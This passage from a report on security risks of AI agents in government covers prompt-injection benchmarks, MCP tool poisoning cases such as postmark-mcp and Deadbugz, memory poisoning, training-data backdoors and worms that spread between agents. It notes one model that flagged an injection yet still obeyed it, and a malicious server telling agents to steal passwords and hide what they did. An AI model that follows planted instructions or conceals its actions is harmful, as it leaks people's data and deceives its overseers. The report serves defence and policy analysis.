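Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event and turned successful attacks into a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Anthropic published results from it in September 2026 in the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded against that model 0.1 percent of the time with one try per scenario and 1.0 percent of the time with 15 tries. With 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most others. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards.

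These attacks were fixed in advance. The same report has a second test, in which an automated attacker called Shade, also from Gray Swan, had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on those very scenarios, against earlier Claude models. The results look very different:

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded | Shade: scenarios hijacked at least once | The same, with Anthropic's injection detectors on |
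|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks much better than Opus 5 did, but it did much worse against Shade. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than either against Shade, which succeeded against it in 0.3 percent of attempts and 7 of 40 scenarios. An agency that chose a model using only the fixed benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for coding work.

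Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 at 15 tries, compared with the 4.8 percent in September. By then, Anthropic's reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the newer attacks probably explain most of the rise. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is impressive, but it also depends on which attacks were tested.

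Kurakin and colleagues published the hardest recent test in November. A team of cooperating AI agents wrote injections, tried them and revised them, with up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacking agents hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the test, in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 percent within 320. They hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 percent of scenarios and each of three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in 99 percent. The attacker's task was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, so a model's tendency to refuse obviously harmful actions offered no protection. The researchers also switched off Google's defenses outside the model, so customers of the finished product should see lower rates.

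*INFUSE* (2026), another independent benchmark, averages results across a mix of models, some as old as Claude 3 Haiku. The measured rate depends on how success is judged. An AI judge counted 19.6 percent of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4 percent of the same runs.

Much of the most detailed evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analyzed Anthropic's report on its earlier Mythos 5 model and noted that the model had become less effective at blocking injections, which Anthropic had disclosed quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The figures also go out of date within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September rates already describe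 the previous version.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs only one success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

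1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). The chance reaches about 50 percent after only 69 attempts. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent lowers the chance over 300 attempts to 26 percent, but about 3,000 attempts bring it back to 95 percent.

Here n counts only malicious documents, so a benefits office that processes ten thousand honest payslips has faced no attempts. Dziemian and colleagues warn that low success rates still matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, but this is true only if someone is attacking through those inputs. As the previous section described, nobody has a good count of how often that happens through the private channels that agencies use.

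Published tests provide results to compare with the formula. Two of them involve older Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a set of strong attacks by Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Observed |
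|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success every time, because p is an average over very different cases. If one payslip wording in a hundred always works on the benefits agent and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 percent. But an attacker who picks one wording and sends it 300 times still has only a 1 percent chance, because a wording that fails once will fail every time. Real cases are less extreme but follow the same pattern. In the competition, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models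 worked again at least half the time when the researchers replayed them, although fewer than one in fifty of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded.

By contrast, if an attacker learns something from each failure, p rises with every attempt, and a formula based on the early rate gives too low a figure. CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times, whereas a person whose first payslip failed would change the wording. There is some evidence of such learning in the competition. Successes against most models accumulated at a fairly steady pace, but for several the pace picked up after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it.

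Detection can lower p again. Three hundred suspicious applications might prompt the office to look at its agent, and Anthropic notes that real attackers also risk exposure each time they try. But this protection only works if someone examines failed injections. Otherwise, the attacker can keep practicing without being detected.

Attempts on different agencies are also linked. If twenty agencies use the same model with similar software, a wording that works or fails at one will probably do the same at many others. The chance that at least one agency's agent is hijacked is then lower than the formula gives, but when one is hijacked, several may be. This could be worse for the government as a whole than if the attempts were independent.

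### What the tests miss about government

A success rate measures how often the agent takes the attacker's action. A test in a simulated mailbox with invented messages can't show how much damage the same action would do through the benefits agent's account, which can open every case record. CAISI's advice to look at each task separately is more useful to an agency than any overall average, because a 2 percent chance that the agent mails out medical letters is a much more serious risk than a 2 percent chance that it mislabels a note.

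Attackers may also benefit when the action they want resembles routine government work. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacking model was better at making the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A request to record someone's blood pressure would be odd for an agent that manages tutoring bookings, but a request to open another person's record would be normal for the benefits agent, which might need that record to check household income.

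**Determined attackers.** The same team varied the strength of the attacking model. None of three weaker Gemini models hijacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but another copy of Argon succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios. A low success rate measured against last year's attackers can therefore be out of date. A foreign intelligence service has time and can rent or download strong models, but it usually lacks feedback. A test attacker sees the result of each try within seconds, while someone attacking the benefits office has to wait for a letter in the post. Practicing on the same commercial model elsewhere would make up for part of that handicap, because attacks carry over well between systems.

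**Long tasks.** In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the agent had one turn to respond to the planted text, and Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next step. A caseworking agent may read dozens of documents in a run, some of which contain instructions it should follow, such as an applicant's request for large print or for letters to be sent to a social worker. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer workflows that include such helpful instructions from third parties. These instructions make the problem harder because an agent can't protect itself by ignoring every request in a document. Whether long tasks raise or lower the overall success rate is still unclear. They give an attacker more openings, but a theft that takes many steps can fail at any step.

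**Older models.** Agencies can use only the models that their approved platforms offer, and approval takes time. Hegseth tried to shorten that delay by ordering that new models reach military users within 30 days of release. The delay can leave agencies with models that are much easier to hijack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collected attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the DeepMind test, attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 percent of scenarios, compared with 34 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models are not always more resistant, however. Sonnet 5 did better against Shade than the newer Fable 5.1, so an agency needs results for the exact version it runs.

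An agency also needs to know which safeguards come with the version of the model it uses. Anthropic's detectors cut Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26 to 2.05 percent of attempts. The company runs them in many of its own products, but an agency that reaches the model through another supplier's cloud may not get them. Public tests are beginning to cover complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest, with large prizes, for injections against agents as companies deploy them.

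The government has no settled method of its own for measuring how often hijacking attempts succeed. In early 2026, CAISI was still asking industry how to test and monitor agents in real use, with replies due by March 9. Until such a method exists, an agency can get the most informative figure by attacking a copy of its own agent that has the same permissions but made-up records.

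## Compromise through tools, stored memory and other agents

Besides documents, an agent's context window contains tool descriptions written by suppliers, notes from earlier runs and results from other agents. The model itself comes from a training process that the agency never saw. These routes are usually harder for an attacker to reach than an upload form, but a successful attack can last much longer. Hidden text in a payslip affects the run in which the agent opens it, whereas hidden text in a tool description enters every run until someone removes the tool.

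### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has become the de facto standard, according to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). A tool's supplier provides a small program called an MCP server, which any agent with an MCP client can use.

Suppose the benefits office connects its agent to a company's server that checks postal addresses. When a run starts, the office's software requests details of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The software copies all of this into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. If the model picks the address checker, the software sends the address to the company's server.

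The company therefore writes text that the model processes alongside the office's own instructions, and the protocol does not restrict what a tool description may contain. The address checker's description could include an instruction to first look up ten case records and send them along for verification. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The company has no access to the case records, but the agent does, so the agent again becomes a confused deputy. The security firm Trail of Bits explained in *Jumping the line* (2025) that the attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the description is already in the context window when the model decides how to use other tools.

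In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to hand over the user's messages without asking for permission. According to the NSA, the server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often such attacks work. They gave each agent a harmless request, a server with five ordinary tools for handling files and web requests, and a second server with a poisoned tool. They also planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. They ran 9,720 tests, one for each combination of 12 software set-ups, 18 models and 45 attacks.

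The attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the tests that produced a result. The secret verifiably reached the recording server in only 12 percent of those successes, so the figure mostly measures how often agents took the attacker's action. The share is low partly because, in about half of the successes, the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server that was designed to log the call and send nothing onward.

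Agent software made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 percent of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The model mattered far more, with attack success rates ranging from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the description as a prompt injection and still made the attacker's call, so a warning in an agent's log does not prove that the agent refused.

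Scanning tool descriptions helps somewhat. A simple pattern-matching scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, but also 7 percent of a set of honest descriptions. It would have more trouble with a description that contains no instructions and only praises the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's five-country guidance warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A supplier could use this to draw calls, and the personal data in them, away from a competing tool. The guidance recommends a standard description format that leaves out persuasive language.

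### Altered tools and look-alikes

In 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The tool, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark kept a genuine version on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not published one on npm, a public registry where developers get software. Someone else put a copy on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

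The attacker did not need to deceive the model. The agent asked the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success, so even a model that resisted every injection would have leaked the same mail. Koi's software caught the change by comparing the new version's behavior with the old one's. A customer could also have found the blind copies in its email logs. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

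Koi estimated that the tool leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organizations. Koi reached those numbers by guessing that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

An attacker who runs a remote server can change a tool without releasing a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarize text. It behaved normally for three tool calls, then sent the agent text with instructions to search the user's computer for passwords and access keys and to hide what it was doing. A reviewer who tried each of the server's two tools once would have seen nothing wrong.

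The person behind Deadbugz tried to spread it by proposing changes to other people's software projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes on August 10, 2026, and most would have added the server to a project's list of tools. When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the proposals, the projects had closed 19 and accepted none. Fogel reported no victims. He advises makers of MCP clients to record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when a customer approves the tool, and to ask for approval again if the definition changes. The NSA found that clients often don't ask again, so a tool can gain new capabilities or access to more data without the user's knowledge.

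Developers often try to prevent such surprises by pinning a tool, or fixing it to one version. An office that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft. But pinning a package does not always pin the other packages it depends on. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that pinned servers silently downloaded new components in tests by the security company Corelight. Pinning also does not control the text that a remote server sends.

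Look-alike names create a similar problem inside the agent's software. According to the NSA, some systems look up a tool by name in both local files and public registries, so an attacker can publish a tool under a familiar name and have the system load it instead. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, 14 of the 45 attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool. One framework, Pydantic AI, refused to register two tools with the same name. Its developers had not designed this rule as a defense against poisoning, but it was the main reason that only 16.6 percent of attacks on the framework succeeded overall.

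Public directories offer little protection against these threats. The security company OX found that marketplaces had vetted none of 15,465 public MCP servers (The Hacker News, *Welcome to the Jungle*, 2026). *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026, fake servers on GitHub posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware before an agent made its first tool call. Attackers also copy skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and add malicious code later. One family of malicious skills was downloaded 1.7 million times (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

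### Memory and reference collections

Many agents have a memory, a store of facts, preferences and summaries that the software saves after one run and adds to the context window in later ones. The notes that the benefits agent saves to cases are a simple form of memory. An agency may also give its agents a reference collection, such as policy manuals and past decisions, which the software searches for relevant passages.

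An attacker who gets an entry into either store can affect runs long after the original document has left the context window. A payslip could lead the benefits agent to save a note that the office has already verified the applicant's income. Next year's run would then start with a false statement that looks like part of the office's own records.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an entry keeps working in *MemoryDojo*. They joined AgentDojo's simulated tasks into sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. Each session started with a fresh context window containing the new task and whatever the memory system retrieved. The researchers added the attacker's text only once, to a tool result in the first session. They counted the sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.

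The researchers tested the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with five open-source memory systems, using 93 sequences for each. They first used plain attack text and then text that another AI model had refined by trial and error for each memory system. In another test, they filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before running longer sequences that mixed all four AgentDojo settings.

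| Memory system | Plain text: stored in memory | Plain text: later hijack | Refined text: later hijack | Later hijack in mixed tasks, with memory already filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 99% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora (facts linked to fuller records) | 98% | 39% | 67% | 45% |

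The refined text often had no effect at first. With A-MEM, it hijacked the first session in 19 percent of sequences but a later session in 71 percent. A test that covers only one session, like the standard AgentDojo test, would miss many of these attacks.

A well-filled memory gave some protection because the attacker's text had to compete with more legitimate entries. In the mixed sequences, filled memories returned the attacker's text less often than empty ones did, and the agent pursued the attacker's aim in at most 5 percent of later tasks. With Memora, that was still enough to affect 45 percent of the sequences. A benefits office would need to worry about the 45 percent figure if a single false note could make someone lose a month's support.

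Deleting the planted entry may not end the attack, because an agent that acts on the entry can save a record of what it did, and that record may repeat the instruction. In 63 percent of the later sessions in which A-MEM returned the refined text, it returned at least one copy that had appeared in memory after the first session. Yang and colleagues traced these copies by comparing the memory before and after each run. An investigator can do the same only if the office keeps snapshots of the memory.

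An agent's vulnerability also depends on how it loads its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. Hermes was much more vulnerable to every kind of attack in the comparison. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) placed up to five harmless tasks between the planting of a malicious rule and its use, and in several settings the attack still worked most of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content also caused commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to save false memories about a user.

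Yang and colleagues tested later sessions of a single agent, so their results do not show how often a planted entry reaches other people. Some evidence suggests that shared stores allow this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users in which an agent returned one user's entries to another because all entries were stored together. Separating entries by user, or checking who owned an entry before using it, blocked the leak. The same measures should stop one applicant's false note from entering another applicant's case, but they would not protect a library of policy manuals, which every run is supposed to read.

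An agent can also carry instructions from one session to the next in ordinary files. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), malicious skills left files in one session that other skills used in the next. The attack succeeded in 65 percent of 1,890 runs. In 53 percent of the runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

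### Models with a hidden trigger

Someone who can alter a model's training data or weights (the numbers that determine its output) may be able to plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears in its context window. In the benefits office, the trigger could be an odd phrase that an attacker types on an application form.

Mahmood's figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. By that assumption, an attack that needed 250 documents on the smallest model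 would have needed about 5,000 on the largest.

This does not show that any deployed model has a backdoor, or that 250 documents would be enough to plant one. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The main backdoor tested was also simple, making the model produce nonsense when triggered. Training a model to steal case records through an agent's tools while otherwise behaving normally would probably be harder. Companies also filter their data and train their models in several further stages. A controlled experiment cannot show how many poisoned documents would get through a particular company's filters or still have an effect after the later training.

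A successful backdoor would last until the agency replaced the model or retraining removed the behavior. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because the testers don't know the trigger. An agency that downloads a model can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's to check whether someone swapped the weights after publication, but this won't detect poisoned training data.

Agencies that further train models on their own files face this risk more directly. A benefits office that trained a model on past applications would be using text written by strangers, some of whom may have submitted more than one application.

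### Spread between agents

The five-country guidance describes a scenario in which an attacker targets a system of planning, retrieval and execution agents. One agent selects a malicious tool, which returns harmful instructions that compromise a second agent. Because the agents trust one another's messages, the attacker also gains access to sensitive material in the system's reference collection.

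The benefits office could run into this while trying to make its system safer. Suppose it splits the work among three agents, one to plan the review, one to read the documents and one to write the letters. The agent that reads payslips can no longer send anything out, which appears to remove one of the three conditions for data theft. But if that agent copies a hidden instruction into its summary, the letter-writing agent receives the instruction from inside the system and may follow it. The NSA therefore advises organizations to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even from a component they have vetted.

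Instructions can spread widely among agents under favorable conditions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a 2024 simulation in which up to one million agents chatted in random pairs and spread a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. Random pairing allows very fast growth. If every affected agent passed the jailbreak to an unaffected partner in each round, the number affected would double each time, growing from one to about a million in 20 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an input that worked on one was likely to work on the rest.

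Government agents do not contact each other at random, and a malicious message may fail. An attack keeps growing only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, injections from one agent to another succeeded in 16 of 120 tests, or 13 percent. At that rate, each compromised agent would have to message about eight others for the attack to grow. A system of three agents is much too small for that, but the attacker may only need to reach the agent that can send letters.

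Later experiments used more realistic agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that self-spreading instructions moved between agents in an isolated test system, with five different models. The researchers expect the instructions to spread more slowly in practice, because real channels carry many other messages and some operators restrict what their agents can do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes instructions that spread through saved files, which agents built on different software load in later sessions. Restarting the agents would not remove such an attack, because each would load the files again. Investigators would have to find and clean every affected file, and they would need the logs of all the agents involved to trace the first instruction.

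### What government procurement adds

A government agency rarely builds an agent alone. A contractor may write the standing instructions and choose the tools, and those tools may come from companies the agency has never dealt with. Koi warned that developers adopt MCP servers that appear in no asset inventory and go through no vendor risk assessment. The NSA advises organizations to list every MCP agent and tool they run, with its version and patch history, and to scan their networks for unapproved servers. The NSA also prefers local servers for private data. An agency that buys a finished service can follow this advice only if its contract entitles it to the necessary information.

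The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to consult CISA's documents on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. After Koi's warning, an agency with an accurate SBOM could have searched it for version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. The list would have been little help against Deadbugz, which changed only the text that its server sent, because an ordinary SBOM records packages and versions, not the wording of prompts or tool descriptions. It also omits entries in an agent's memory. The directorate's guidance includes a reference to a G7 working group's paper on component lists for AI, so governments have begun to consider what a fuller list should contain.

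Each review matters more when offices share platforms such as GenAI.mil or assessments such as FedRAMP's. One careful review can protect many offices that lack the staff to do their own. But a poisoned tool or reference collection on a shared platform could reach all of those offices, and an assessment does not cover later changes to a tool's description.

When few suppliers are approved, agencies have few models to choose from. This limits how much they can improve an agent's resistance to tool poisoning, which depends mainly on its model. Agencies that choose the same model would also share any backdoor in it.

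Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for checking tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. A government buyer has more leverage than two researchers and could write that responsibility into its contracts. It could also require suppliers to seek new approval whenever a tool's description changes.

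## Agents built by agency staff

A government employee can now make an agent without writing code or buying anything. The employee describes a task to a chatbot, answers its questions, attaches files and shares the result with colleagues. Such an agent can do harm even without an attacker if its maker gave it too much access or unclear instructions. The largest known case of staff building agents is at the US Defense Department.

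### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

The Department of War opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. In March 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool for making agents. In its notice *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department told all three million personnel that they could build their own assistants with "absolutely no coding experience needed".

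By mid-April, less than five weeks later, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions. An unnamed official gave these figures in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one person using one agent once, and there were about 180,000 sessions a week.

That is about 11 sessions per agent over the whole period, or fewer than two a week. Some popular agents may have thousands of sessions a week, in which case most of the others would fall well below the average. Many were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. The agents do less work than their number suggests, but an abandoned agent may still hold files and access that nobody is monitoring.

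The newest figure is more than half a million custom agents, with over 40,000 built in the first week. It comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool. According to the page, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had expected users to build a handful.

Officials' figures for GenAI.mil use are not always consistent. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, another senior official gave a higher figure (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two officials may have been counting different things.

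Some of this growth comes from staff shortages and pressure from leaders rather than enthusiasm. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research directorate, said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program while the war with Iran added to everyone's work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes him as saying that staff were "pressurized to use" the platform and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it. People who build agents because their office is short-staffed have little time to test them.

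### What these agents can do

Many of the agents only draft text. Some of the most popular draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation or exercise, or staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyze financial data and strategy documents. A human is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

An agent like that may be little more than a chatbot with saved instructions and a few attached files. If it has no tool for sending messages or changing records, a mistake has no effect until someone acts on it. The benefits agent, which can send letters without approval, is more dangerous than a hundred thousand agents that only write drafts for careful readers.

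The department advertised the agents for more than drafting. According to its launch notice, they can carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". The notice does not mention whether an agent can send email, change a record or run code, and those capabilities matter more for security than the number of agents.

In August 2026 staff gained a second way to build assistants when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model to GenAI.mil. The department's version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for a particular job. They are meant for repeatable work, such as filling out travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

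Elsewhere in the department, Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). These agents would work on the networks themselves, so an error could do far more harm than a mistake in a draft. However, the people building them specialize in network security, whereas Agent Designer is open to everyone.

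### What the platform's approval covers

Officials describing the safeguards on GenAI.mil mostly point to the platform. Its agents have an authorization to operate (ATO) at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the cloud level for more sensitive unclassified information. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said this shows that the system "meets rigorous security controls", and that the department maintains the authorization through a framework with "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, also praised a test and evaluation team that has been working out how to assess the safety and reliability of workflows that include AI.

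Such an authorization is valuable because it means officials have judged the environment fit to hold sensitive files, which nobody has done for a free chatbot on someone's phone. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform existed, largely through what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". Without an approved tool, overworked staff would probably paste documents into unapproved ones.

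The authorization describes a system, however, and an agent's behavior also depends on choices that its maker makes later.

| | Settled when officials approve the platform | Settled when someone builds an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How sensitive the information on the platform may be | Which files and data sources this agent can open |
| Instructions | How the platform hosts the models | What the agent should do, and what it should do when a request is unclear |
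| Users | Who may log in | Who can use this agent, and whose access it works with |
| Changes | How the supplier updates the platform | Whether anyone checks the agent again after its maker edits it |

An agent might collect shipping schedules, maintenance records and leave rosters for a weekly summary. Each document may be unclassified and proper to store at IL5, but together they may show when a unit will deploy. Officials approved the platform before anyone had thought of this agent, so their approval cannot settle whether one agent should combine these documents.

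IL5 is also hard to reconcile with the five-country guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Pentagon sought IL5 so that staff could work with sensitive unclassified information, and one use suggested in the launch notice is for analysts to turn images containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos.

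Some agents may still be reviewed individually, by the test team or under a unit's own rules. The department also issued guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the guidance as procedures for developing software with AI's help. Agent Designer writes an agent from a user's description, so the guidance could arguably apply to it. But when officials answered concerns about agents running amok, they cited the platform's authorization and the test team's work on methods, and did not describe a check that every agent must pass.

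A full human review of every agent would be impractical. At one hour per agent, the first 103,000 would take one person about 50 working years, and half a million would take about 240. The department would need automatic checks for most agents and human review for the few that can reach sensitive data or take actions. To sort them, it would first need to know what each agent can do.

Stanley said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. His stated concern was a shortage of computing capacity, not security. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information even among people with clearances. If the tools for building agents are extended there too, a careless choice about sharing could expose classified information as well as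 CUI.

### Rules for individual agents

NIST is working on security controls specifically for agents but has not finished them. Agencies already choose controls for their systems from NIST's general catalog, SP 800-53, which covers matters such as access, logging and accounts. NIST writes overlays for particular kinds of systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and extra guidance, tailored from the standard baselines.

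An overlay for agents would be useful because the general controls leave so much to interpretation. The catalog's rule of least privilege, for instance, limits a user or program to the access its task needs. An official can apply that to payroll software, whose task is fixed. But when thirty people use an agent for different jobs, each agency now has to decide for itself what "its task" means.

In August 2025, NIST published its concept paper proposing five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of October 20, 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases. (A September executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", hence the title.) Only the overlay for predictive AI, which estimates risks or forecasts demand,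 had even an annotated outline. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by December 18. It should give agencies a common vocabulary, but it is about attacks, and many faults in staff-built agents don't involve an attacker.

Other federal rules apply mainly when an agency buys something. In June 2026, FedRAMP finalized rules for 20x, a faster way of assessing cloud services (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). In November, the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). An agency can use the certification to judge Perplexity's service, but not to find out whether an employee later connects that service to the wrong folder.

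Rules from the White House budget office (OMB) leave a similar gap. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) reminds large agencies that the law forbids them to sign a technology contract until their chief information officer has reviewed and approved it. An employee who builds an agent inside a service the agency already pays for signs no contract, so building the agent doesn't trigger that review. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also works through contracts. It requires agencies to include terms on unbiased output when they buy language models and to give users a way to report violations. An agent could meet all of those terms and still have permission to open every file the agency holds.

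The budget office's broader policies, which the White House (2025) announced that April, were meant to speed up adoption. Lynne Parker, then a senior White House science official, said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Agencies must still report on how they manage the risks of high-impact uses, but the inventory of AI uses exempts the Defense Department and was not designed to list every assistant an employee makes.

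### Common building faults

Suppose a supervisor at a benefits office builds an agent one afternoon to answer caseworkers' questions, look up cases and draft letters. By the following week, thirty colleagues are using it. The supervisor knows the work well but has no training in security. Each mistake in this example is easy to make with any tool that lets people connect an agent to their files.

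The supervisor begins by giving the agent too much access, because connecting the whole shared drive takes one click and picking out the right folders takes an hour. Somebody complains when an agent fails for lack of access, but nobody notices excess access because the agent still works. The five-country guidance gives two examples of the same mistake: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

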